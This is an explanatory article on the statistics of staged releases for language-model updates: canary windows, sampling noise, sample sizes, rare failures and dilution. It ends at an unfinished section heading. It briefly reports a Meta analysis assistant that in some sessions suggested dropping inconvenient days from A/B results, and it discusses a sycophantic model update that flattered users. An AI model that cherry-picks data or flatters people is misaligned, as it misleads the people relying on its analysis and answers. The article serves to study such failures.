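# Why canary windows and live metrics miss regressions in language model updates

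## How an update to a language model is released in stages

A large language model is a program that writes text by estimating, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are public assistants that run on such models, which the companies change often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list at least eight changes made between 10 January and 16 March 2026 to how ChatGPT answers.

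Developers intend each change to a language model as an improvement, but some changes make an outcome that matters worse, which engineers call a regression. To keep regressions away from most people, developers use a staged rollout, in which they give the new version to a growing share of users. The canary window is the period when only a small group has the new version and the developer watches that group before going further. If something goes wrong, a rollback returns users to the earlier version.

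Staged release comes from ordinary software, where it has a good record. Its record with language models is more mixed, partly because of the nature of a model update and partly because of the limits on what a canary release can measure. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of regressions that passed their checks and reached the public.

### What an update can be

The most obvious update is a new set of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI describes how it produces one in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) (sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest). Engineers take a pre-trained base model and train it further on examples of good answers. Then they let it write its own answers, score these with a mixture of reward signals, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring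 answers more likely. They test many small adjustments separately and combine them into one candidate. OpenAI calls the result a mainline update, and it released five major ones for GPT-4o in the year after the model's launch in May 2024.

An update can also leave the weights unchanged and alter only the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its tool for programmers, that limited the text between the model's actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, its engineers later removed lines from the prompt one by one, ran a broader set of tests, and found that the line had lowered two different models' performance on one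 test by 3%.

Default settings also matter, including the one that controls how long many current models reason in text before they answer. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the standard reasoning time for one of its models because users seemed to prefer quicker replies. It also shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake and took 25 days to fix it. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high effort to medium because long reasoning could make the program look frozen. It added notices telling people they could change the setting back, but most kept the new default. After complaints, Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

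Finally, there is the serving code, which spreads a model over many chips, directs each request to a server and picks each next fragment from the model's probabilities. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a misconfiguration in this layer that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, even though the model's weights had not changed.

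These kinds of update differ greatly in the time and effort they take. Two members of Google's Gemini safety team described the difference in *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI* (2026), an episode of the Google SRE Prodcast. Ferreira said that even a small round of extra training takes weeks, and that putting a finished model into service takes several hours or days. Barnes pointed out that system instructions can change at any time with very little effort. A release process that checks only new weights would therefore miss the updates that are easiest to make.

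### The canary release in ordinary software

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's workbook on site reliability, defines the canary as the part of a service that receives a change and the control as the rest. The name comes from the caged canaries that coal miners once took underground because toxic gas overcame the birds sooner than it overcame people.

A rollout tool first installs the new version on a small part of the service. Google's *Testing for Reliability* gives 0.1% of user traffic as the usual starting point. The other servers keep running the old version, and both groups handle real requests during the same hours. People use a service differently on a Monday and on a Sunday, so engineers who replaced everything at once and compared this week with last week could not tell whether a difference came from the update or from a change in usage. For that reason, Google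 calls before-and-after comparisons risky.

Software then compares the versions on live metrics, which are numbers it computes from real use, such as the share of requests that end in an error. It has to compute these separately for each version. In Google's worked example, the new version receives 5% of the traffic and fails on 20% of those requests. The error rate across the whole service is 1%, which can pass for ordinary noise, but a chart split by version shows the fault clearly.

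*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the system that makes this comparison inside Google for hundreds of thousands of changes a day. Each check applies a statistical test to one metric from the canary and the control, for example to see whether the crash rate or the ratio of errors to requests has risen significantly. If any check fails unexpectedly, the release fails. The system needs at least five minutes of data and returns a pass or fail rather than a probability, so that the rollout tool can act on the result immediately.

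If the new version passes, the tool releases it to more users. Google's rule of thumb is to increase the share of users tenfold every 24 hours, from 0.1% to 1%, then 10%, then everyone on the fourth day. If the new version fails, the tool pauses the release, restores the old version or calls an engineer. This guidance is several years old, but Google's page for the rewritten edition of *Site Reliability Engineering* still lists both the workbook chapter and the paper by Davidovič and Beyer as reading on releases.

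This procedure is unusually good at catching crashes and slow responses. A broken request fails immediately and unambiguously, and the server logs the failure whether or not the user complains. A typical defect also affects a steady fraction of requests, so failures accumulate within minutes on a busy service. The metrics still need to be chosen carefully. Google suggests leaving out "page not found" errors, because a mistyped link can cause them as easily as a bad release can. It also prefers not to judge a web service by processor usage, which may rise without any user noticing. Davidovič and Beyer want metrics that stay flat while a service is healthy and jump when it is not, and they report that such metrics are "surprisingly rare".

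The benefits seem real but are hard to measure. Davidovič and Beyer say their system has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users would see. Both are operators' own estimates. Davidovič and Beyer add that teams at Google without the system have noticeably more serious incidents, but those teams may differ from the others in more than their release tools.

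### What a small share limits

The case for a canary is mostly arithmetic. If a fault hits a fixed fraction of conversations, then

conversations harmed = conversations per day × share on the new version × days × failure rate.

The table gives the expected number of failures each day from a common fault and from a rare one. The figures are for an imaginary service that has 10 million conversations a day and follows the tenfold schedule, and they assume that nobody stops the release.

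| Day | Share on the new version | Conversations with it | Failures at 1 in 5 | Failures at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1% | 100,000 | 20,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 10% | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 10 |
| 4 | 100% | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100 |

The canary would catch the common fault before the release reached the second row. In the first five minutes, the canary handles about 35 conversations and about seven of them fail, which is enough to reveal the fault if the old version almost never fails. Releasing the update to everyone at once would have harmed about 7,000 people in the same five minutes.

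The rare fault causes about 11 failures among more than a million conversations in the three days before full release, then 100 a day until someone notices. Sending the update only a small share of conversations reduces the harm and the evidence by the same factor. Running the canary longer helps, since ten days at 1% yield as many expected failures as one day at 10%. But Google points out that a team that releases daily cannot run a canary for a week without running several at once, which Google strongly advises against because overlapping canaries contaminate each other's signals.

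The formula also assumes that harm grows in proportion to use. In Google's experience, most bugs behave that way, but some bugs corrupt data that later requests read, and the harm from those grows faster than traffic.

### How developers of language models review and stage their releases

OpenAI's May 2025 account describes the steps a candidate model goes through before release. It first goes through offline evaluations, which are tests on prepared sets of prompts without live users. These cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. Experienced model designers also spend a lot of time talking to the model to catch what the automated tests miss, which OpenAI internally calls "vibe checks".

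Safety evaluations can block a launch. At the time, they mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also measured hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. For its most advanced models, it checks whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it has people inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behaviour (red teaming).

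The public first receives the update at this point, through a small A/B test, in which the developer randomly assigns users to the old or the new version during the same period and compares the two groups. Google regards a canary release as in effect an A/B test, and the designs are much the same, but the two use different measurements. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers people preferred, and patterns of use. Unlike an error code, which records an event, a thumbs-up records a user's opinion of an answer, often before the user has had any chance to find out whether the answer was good. OpenAI wrote its account because it had to begin withdrawing an update that had done well in this A/B test four days after the rollout started, a case discussed in its own section below.

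Anthropic described a similar process in September 2025. It uses benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, then engineers do spot checks and the update goes to small canary groups. After the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026, it began requiring a broad suite of evaluations, run for each model, for every change to that product's system prompt. Any change that might trade away some intelligence also gets a gradual rollout and a soak period, a fixed wait at a small share of users before the release widens. At Google, Barnes described offline testing before launch that includes automated red teaming, in which software tries both hostile and innocent inputs. After launch, his team follows thumbs-down ratings, written comments and social media, which he called a "very partial glimpse" of what people experience. He also recommends watching how often safety filters fire, because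 a jump from 5% to 10% probably means something has changed. Some vendors have applied the ordinary canary to business software almost unchanged. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026), for example, proposes sending about a tenth of live traffic to a changed AI agent, with automatic rollback.

Live monitoring can work for a language model when there is a suitable metric. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated tools had detected a rise in content flags.

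Other stages have more to do with who gets a model first. According to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026), OpenAI planned to give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before the public, at the request of the Trump administration. In July, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT to paying customers but not free users. The same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks. Staff saw failures that the company's evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring from what it had learned, and restored limited access.

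Stages like these reduce exposure, and the internal trial evidently revealed real problems. But partners, subscribers and employees are not a random sample of users, and a release by plan or by invitation has no matching control group on the old version, so it can reveal a glaring fault and still miss a modest decline. Outsiders also have little basis for judging the A/B tests and canaries, because neither OpenAI's May 2025 account nor Anthropic's two postmortems include the share of users, the length of the window or the result that would stop a release.

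### What a canary needs

Engineers seldom have to spell out the requirements for a canary to work, because crashes meet them so easily. Four of the requirements concern the harm and a fifth concerns the comparison between the old and new versions. An update to a language model can fail any of them.

A canary can catch a harm only if the harm happens within the window. Google has a version of this rule for slow jobs such as video encoding, which says that the canary must last at least as long as one unit of work. For a chatbot, the relevant unit may be a habit of confiding in it that forms over weeks, or a program it wrote that runs for half a year before anyone finds the flaw. The harm also has to happen often enough for someone to count it, which the rare fault in the table did not.

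Some metric also has to record the harm. A server logs crashes, but nothing logs that a user believed a wrong answer. The metric must also move in the direction that signals harm. Error rates rise when software breaks, but approval ratings may rise when a model starts to flatter people, which would look like an improvement.

Finally, the baseline must stay fixed during the comparison. If the old version changes during the same days, or if several updates overlap, the difference between the two groups no longer isolates the effect of any one change. The following sections take these requirements in turn, starting with counting, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time even when nothing has changed.

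## Random variation in answers and how many conversations a comparison needs

A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, so a developer comparing two versions may need a large number of conversations to separate the effect of the update from this variation.

### Where the variation comes from

The serving code draws each token (a fragment of text) at random, using probabilities that the model computes from the text so far. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Each token affects the probabilities of later ones, so a different draw early in an answer can change everything after it. Engineers call this variation sampling nondeterminism.

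Some randomness remains even at temperature zero, where the serving code always takes the most likely token. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that an open model from Alibaba gave 80 different answers when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, with 992 going on to place Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

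The variation comes from rounding. A chip keeps only a limited number of digits, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order in which it adds the numbers. That order depends on how many requests the server processes together, because the software divides up the arithmetic differently for large and small batches. Batch size depends on how busy the service is. Running the same batch twice gives identical results, but users don't control which other requests are in their batch.

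The same rounding affects answers at ordinary temperatures. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities in four open models, on three Nvidia processors and one from Huawei. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. They ran each model on a single chip, which they regard as the best case, so services that spread a model over many chips probably see more variation.

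Engineers can remove the effect of rounding, but the model then runs more slowly. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the arithmetic so that its order no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a test job took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34% in the serving program SGLang.

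Getting the same answer to the same prompt every time would help a developer check a change to serving code that should not affect the text, because any difference would point to a fault. It would help much less with new weights or a new system prompt, which are supposed to change the answers. Almost every answer will differ whether the new version is better or worse, so the developer has to score the answers and compare the two versions' success rates. Those rates also vary by chance, so the comparison needs a statistical test.

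### The size of sample a given drop requires

Suppose the old version succeeds on a share p of tasks and the new one on a share p − δ. If each version handles n tasks, its observed success rate varies around the true rate with a standard deviation of about √(p(1−p)/n). The difference between the two observed rates has a standard deviation of about √(2p(1−p)/n).

The developer then makes two choices. A significance level of 5% means treating a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 of those standard deviations, so that a harmless update sets off an alarm one time in twenty. Statistical power of 80% means catching a real drop of size δ four times in five, which requires the drop to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond the threshold. The drop must therefore equal about 2.8 standard deviations. Solving for n gives

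n ≈ 16 · p(1−p) / δ² tasks per group.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which proposes a method of regression testing for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps, often with tools), gives the formula for any significance level and power. The formula divides by δ², so halving the drop that a developer wants to detect quadruples the sample. The table uses a slightly fuller formula that allows for the new version's own variance, and starts from a success rate of 80%.

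| True success rate of the new version | Tasks per group for 80% power | Chance of detecting the drop with 2,900 tasks per group |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1,100 | over 99% |
| 77% | 2,900 | 80% |
| 79% | 25,600 | 15% |
| 79.5% | 101,400 | 7% |

A test with 2,900 tasks per group is well suited to detecting a three-point drop but will usually miss a one-point drop. On a service with 10 million daily conversations, a one-point drop means 100,000 more failures a day.

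A canary needs about half the number of tasks in the table, or roughly 13,000 to detect a one-point drop. Its control group is the rest of the service, which is so large that its average has almost no random variation. A canary that receives 0.1% of 10 million daily conversations would collect enough tasks in a little over a day.

That estimate assumes the developer knows whether each conversation succeeded. If only one conversation in a hundred received a rating, the canary would need 1.3 million conversations, which would take 130 days at 0.1% of traffic or 13 days at 1%.

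### Prompts, repeated answers and users

A success rate varies for two reasons: some prompts are harder than others, and a model may solve the same prompt on one run and fail it on the next. If a developer tests m prompts and collects r answers to each, the variance of the average score is

B/m + W/(m·r),

where B is the variance between prompts and W the variance between repeated answers to one prompt. Repetition reduces only the second term, and more prompts reduce both.

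*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports results for an Anthropic Sonnet model on 87 tasks, with a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between repeats of the same task. Running each task once therefore gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points in the model's estimated success rate. Running each task five times, for 435 runs in all, lowers it only to 4.2 points. Running 435 different tasks of the same kind once each would lower it to 2.1 points.

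Repeated runs help more in an offline evaluation where both versions answer the same fixed prompts. Each prompt's difficulty affects both scores and largely cancels out of the difference, so the main source of noise is variation between repeated answers. Extra runs make the comparison on those prompts more precise, but they don't test whether the prompts resemble what users ask.

In a live test, conversations are grouped by user, much as answers are grouped by prompt. Developers assign each user to one version, because switching versions between messages would make the results hard to measure and would probably confuse the user. One person's conversations tend to succeed or fail together, because that person keeps asking about the same subjects in the same way. Ten conversations from one user therefore provide less evidence than one conversation from each of ten users.

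The usual correction for this clustering multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per user and ρ measures how alike one user's conversations are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten conversations per user and a ρ of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the 25,600 tasks per group in the table become about 71,700, from about 7,200 users. A developer who ignored the clustering would expect a 5% false alarm rate but get about 24%.

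Clustering also limits the value of a longer window. A second week brings in some new people, but many of its conversations come from users already counted in the first. With a ρ of 0.2, no user can contribute more evidence than five independent conversations would, however long the window runs.

### Many metrics and repeated looks

Release teams usually check more than one metric. If a team tests 100 unrelated metrics at the 5% level, a harmless update will set off about five false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. The team would either roll back nearly every update or learn to ignore alarms.

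The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of metrics. With 100 metrics, the team tests each one at the 0.05% level instead of 5%. To keep 80% power, it needs about 2.4 times as many tasks, so detecting a one-point drop takes about 61,000 per group. If the team applies the correction but keeps the original 25,600 tasks per group, its chance of detecting the drop falls from 80% to about 25%. Bhardwaj recommends the Holm–Bonferroni variant, which recovers some of the lost power by ranking the results and relaxing the threshold step by step.

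Checking one metric repeatedly causes a similar problem. A 5% test has a 5% false alarm rate only if the team fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. A team that checks ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result will raise a false alarm about 19% of the time. But engineers running a canary can't reasonably be expected to ignore the data until the last day.

In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) describe a system that automatically rolls back a retrained prediction model if it performs worse in a canary. The system checks the canary several times and reacts to any gap beyond a fixed margin. They acknowledge that these repeated checks cause more mistaken rollbacks than a single check would, and name two calibrated alternatives. An alpha-spending rule divides the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm among the planned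 checks. A confidence sequence gives a range for the true difference that stays valid however often anyone checks it.

Sequential tests allow a comparison to stop early. The oldest is Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Bhardwaj adapts for agents. After each run, the test updates a score for how much better the results fit a drop of δ than no drop, and it stops as soon as the score crosses an upper or lower boundary. Bhardwaj reports that this cut the number of runs by 78% in his experiments, which covered five models and three scenarios. Engineers at Netflix have also published sequential tests for the company's software canaries. Because it can stop early, a sequential test requires stronger evidence at any given moment than a single planned test would.

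People can also spoil a test by choosing what to look at after seeing the results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that helps Meta's staff analyse A/B tests. Some users asked it whether any seven-day period showed a significant result, or for a reason to drop an inconvenient date, and in some sessions the assistant itself suggested removing bad days. Each extra metric, breakdown or time window adds another chance of a false positive. In a canary, choosing dates this way could hide a regression, because a team that wants to ship has a motive to pick the days when the new version looked fine. Meta now audits the assistant's sessions for such requests, and Daley and colleagues argue that launch decisions should rest on metrics, criteria and a duration the team fixed beforehand.

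### How much agent benchmarks vary

Some of the best measurements of this noise come from tests of coding agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub with automated tests that check each fix. They used two sets of agent software and two temperature settings for each model, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Although nothing changed between runs of the same combination, the best and worst of its ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

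The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. They calculate that detecting a two-point change at that level takes about 9 complete runs of the benchmark for each agent, and detecting a one-point change takes 36. These figures come from the same rule as before, with the variance of a whole run in place of p(1−p). One of their agents solved 31.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. If each run had drawn 500 new tasks instead of repeating the same ones, chance alone would have given a standard deviation of about 2.1 points.

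Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation in results. In one example, two runs at zero on a problem from the web framework Django began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. One run then went on to "search" for a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. The first looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched more widely and solved the problem. A developer who tests at zero may also be testing a worse product than the one users receive. One agent solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and only 20.4% at zero.

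Other benchmarks from 2026 show that a total score can be stable while results on individual tasks vary between runs. In *AgentLens* (2026), the scores from five identical runs of the model GLM-5.1 had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. As a more extreme case, *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy at temperature zero varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs.

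*Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests how well agents make programs run faster. Over three rounds, the scores of eight agents had standard deviations between 0.6 and 3.9 points. The ranking changed little from round to round because the agents' scores were far apart. Detecting a regression is harder, because two versions of one model usually score much closer together than two models from different companies.

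Noise is smaller when a model almost always succeeds or almost always fails. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 tasks five times each through a computer's ordinary screen interface. It earned full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs and never earned full credit on six. Its average score was 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Reliably detecting a two-point change would still take about 13 runs of each version, mainly because there are only 50 tasks.

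*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against applying such figures to other tasks, models and conditions, and advises developers to estimate the noise in their own tests. They can do this by running the unchanged version against itself. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses more repetition than most, with 52 identical runs of each pairing it tests on a single coding task.

### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

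A developer can reduce noise by giving both versions the same prompts and looking only at the cases where one succeeds and the other fails. Prompts that both versions solve, or both fail, don't show which is better. If the versions are equally good, the cases on which they disagree should split about evenly, and McNemar's test checks for a departure from that even split.

The number of prompts it needs depends on ψ, the share on which exactly one version succeeds. For a difference of δ, Sadeghian and colleagues give the formula as

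n ≥ (z_α·√ψ + z_β·√(ψ − δ²))² / δ².

Here z_α is the number of standard deviations the result must exceed to count as evidence, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. The table shows the number of prompts they calculate for their own canary, which uses z_α = 1.

| True difference between versions | Versions disagree on 5% of prompts | On 10% | On 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 67 | 135 | 270 |
| 3 points | 187 | 376 | 753 |
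| 1 point | 1,695 | 3,391 | 6,782 |

These numbers are small partly because the test is lenient. With z_α at 1, the system has about a 16% chance of promoting a new model that is no better than the old one. Sadeghian and colleagues say that a conventional 5% test would roughly double every figure. With the two-sided 5% test used in the earlier examples, detecting a one-point difference with 10% disagreement takes about 7,800 prompts, still far fewer than 25,600 separate tasks per group.

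Sampling nondeterminism reduces the gain. If a model solves a task nine times in ten, two runs of the unchanged model will disagree on it 18% of the time. A suite with many such tasks has a high ψ even when the two versions are identical, so the figures closer to the right-hand column apply. Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces this effect.

Paired tests also require both versions to answer every prompt. Sadeghian and colleagues could do this because they simulated their canary with models that classify rows of data. A chatbot user normally sees an answer from only one version, and their next message depends on it. Paired tests are therefore mainly suited to offline evaluation and replays of past conversations.

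### Telling "no regression" from "not enough evidence"

A comparison may find no significant drop because the new version is fine or because the sample was too small to show one. With 2,900 tasks per group, a comparison misses a one-point regression about 85% of the time. Google's canary system returns only a pass or a fail, and a pass can result from having too little data to detect a modest loss of quality.

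AgentAssay adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to "pass" and "fail". The developer first picks δ, the smallest drop that matters. The verdict is "fail" if the drop is statistically significant and at least as large as δ. It is "pass" only if the drop is not significant and the test had enough power to detect a drop of δ. All other results are "inconclusive".

Bhardwaj illustrates the idea with a simpler test, in which an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time. If 45 of 50 runs succeed, the observed rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. At 100 runs with the same observed rate, the range still starts at about 83%. At 200 runs, it starts just above 85%, and the agent passes.

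Reporting an inconclusive result is more honest, but getting a conclusive one can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent run on a leading model costs $5 to $15. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% on one scenario takes about 200 runs of each version, or $2,000 to $6,000. A suite of 50 scenarios would cost $100,000 to $300,000, and under AgentAssay's rules a single inconclusive scenario keeps the whole suite from passing.

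To reduce the number of runs needed, Bhardwaj proposes recording how an agent behaves, including which tools it uses and how many steps it takes, and testing whether that pattern has changed. He reports that this detected regressions 86% of the time in a setting where pass-or-fail scores detected none. But a change in behaviour may be an improvement, so the method is more useful for helping engineers decide where to look than whether to roll back.

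### Which developers the noise affects

At the largest services, random variation is a poor explanation for missing a common fault. If an assistant has a billion weekly users, a 0.1% canary contains a million people. With one recorded outcome per person and a success rate around 80%, the canary can detect a drop of about 0.11 percentage points, or about 0.17 points after correcting for 100 metrics. If only one user in a hundred leaves a rating, the smallest detectable drop is about 1.1 points before that correction, and a larger canary or another week of data would lower it. Averages this precise can still hide a failure that is rare or confined to a few users.

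A precise estimate also describes only what happened during the canary window. In one of the simulations by Sadeghian and colleagues, which used electricity-price data, a better way of assigning traffic made the canary's estimate 2.3 times tighter but did not lead to better decisions. They suggest that the 300 cases in the window were not representative of the 10,000 that followed.

Smaller providers need more time to detect a regression. A company with 20,000 conversations a day and a 5% canary gathers 1,000 a day from the new version. It can detect a three-point drop in about a day and a half, but a one-point drop takes about 13 days, even if it can score every conversation. A large provider has the same problem when it checks whether an update hurt one business customer. If that customer has 1,000 conversations a week, split evenly between the versions, detecting a one-point drop takes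 about a year. Regressions in long agent tasks take even longer to detect because each user starts only a few of them.

Offline evaluations are small too. With 500 prompts, one answer to each and an 80% success rate, an unpaired comparison can reliably detect only drops of about seven points or more. Pairing the versions' answers by prompt lowers this to about four points if the versions disagree on 10% of prompts. If the 3% loss that Anthropic traced to its Claude Code prompt means three percentage points, one paired run of 500 prompts would have detected it only slightly more than half the time.

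## Rare failures and failures confined to a few users

The sample sizes in the last section apply to drops in quality that affect all users and happen often enough to count. Some of the failures that worry developers most are much rarer, such as a reply that encourages a user's delusion or an agent that deletes the wrong files. Engineers call a failure long-tailed if it is rare per conversation but either severe or numerous across the whole user base. Other failures are fairly common, but only among people who write in one language or whose requests go to one group of servers. A canary could miss these failures even if the model gave the same answer every time.

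### The chance of seeing a failure at all

If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of at least one failure among n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a canary of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing one. After full release, the same fault causes 10,000 failures per billion conversations. The table uses the imaginary service from the first section, with 10 million conversations a day and a tenfold schedule.

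| Failure rate | Chance of at least one by the end of day 1 (10,000 conversations) | Day 2 (110,000) | Day 3 (1.11 million) | Failures per billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 67% | over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 10% | 67% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1% | 11% | 100 |

These are the chances that the failure happens. For the canary to catch it, someone also has to notice.

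The failure rate can be surprisingly high even when a canary shows no failures. If a developer checks n conversations and finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate p at 95% confidence is the rate that would produce this result only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 conversations without a failure, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion conversations. Lowering the upper limit to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 conversations without a failure.

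The rule assumes that whoever checks the conversations recognises every failure. A checker who spots only half of them doubles the ceiling to 6/n.

Many rare failures also happen with the old version, so the developer has to compare two small rates. If the old version fails once in 100,000 conversations and the new one fails twice, a canary needs about 1.2 million conversations to detect the difference with 80% power. In that many conversations, the old version would fail about 12 times and the new one about 24. The imaginary service would reach that total only after it had given the update to everyone.

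### What failure-free running can prove

Engineers of safety-critical systems faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as the one for civil airliners, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. They asked what a tester can conclude after t hours without a failure. For a tester who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of running for another u hours without a failure is

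t / (t + u).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. To show that a program will probably run for a billion hours without failing, a tester needs a billion failure-free hours, which is about 114,000 years.

The same formula applies to conversations. If the imaginary service has no failures in 10,000 canary conversations, the chance that it has none in its next 10 million is about 0.1%.

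A real developer would start with some opinion about reliability, because the old version may have run for months without serious trouble. But Littlewood and Strigini show that the conclusion from testing then depends almost entirely on that opinion. In one of their examples, a tester who needs a median of a million hours to the first failure, but can test for only a thousand hours, essentially has to believe in the million-hour figure before testing starts.

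They also doubted that a program's good record could carry over to a changed version. Software fails on particular combinations of events rather than when a load exceeds a limit, so engineers cannot assume that a small change will have a small effect. No one had a convincing measure of how similar two programs are, either. Even after a repair, the only way to be confident that it had introduced no new fault seemed to be a long run without failures. By that reasoning, much of the evidence gathered before an update no longer applies after it.

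Testing also finds the easy faults first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed data from a command and control system. When the estimated mean time to the next failure reached 289 units, testing had taken 22 times as long as that estimate. When the estimate reached 1,054 units, testing had taken 70 times as long as the new estimate. Data from some large systems suggested that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A test on a few machines would almost certainly miss such a fault, but the fault would appear about 200 times a year across a million machines.

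A service that handles 10 million conversations a day reaches a billion in 100 days, so even a modest safety target, looser than the standard for an airliner, soon requires more evidence than a canary can supply.

### Dilution

A failure that affects only some users can be frequent among them and still barely move the average. Suppose a fault changes a metric by δ among a share s of the traffic and leaves everyone else alone. The average over all users then changes by only s·δ. Putting that into the sample-size formula from the last section gives

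n ≈ 16 · p(1−p) / (s·δ)².

The sample needed to detect a fault grows as 1/s², where s is the share of traffic it affects. A fault that affects a tenth of the traffic therefore takes about a hundred times as much data to detect as the same fault affecting all of it. This effect is called dilution.

For example, suppose 1% of rated answers normally get a thumbs-down and a fault raises that rate to 2% for the affected users. The table gives the number of rated answers each group needs for 80% power, first with all users pooled and then with the affected users alone.

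| Share of traffic affected | Overall thumbs-down rate | Rated answers per group, averaging everyone | Rated answers per group, examining the affected users alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 163,000 | 23,000 |
| 0.8% | 1.008% | 24 million | 290,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.001% | 1.6 billion | 2.3 million |

The 0.8% row uses the share of requests that a routing fault at Anthropic initially affected in August 2025, a case the next section covers. The developer needs only about 2,300 rated answers from the affected users, but because they provide fewer than one answer in a hundred, collecting those takes about 290,000 rated answers overall. Seeing the fault in the average takes 24 million, about 84 times as many. If users rated one conversation in a hundred, 290,000 ratings would take 29 million conversations per group and 24 million would take 2.4 billion.

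Developers rarely know in advance which slice of users to examine, but checking many slices takes fewer extra ratings than one might expect. With a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 slices, the developer in the example needs about 7,100 rated answers from the affected slice instead of 2,300. That requires about 890,000 rated answers overall, still far fewer than 24 million.

Checking metrics by slice catches a fault only if the developer checks the affected slice. Developers can easily split traffic by country, language, device or subscription, and they would also need to split it by server type to isolate a routing fault. The number of combinations grows quickly, and a fault may affect only long conversations in Korean that include an uploaded file. Some slices depend on what people say or on their state of mind, which servers don't record. To find those users, the developer needs a classifier,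 a program that reads conversations and flags the relevant ones.

### Finding vulnerable users

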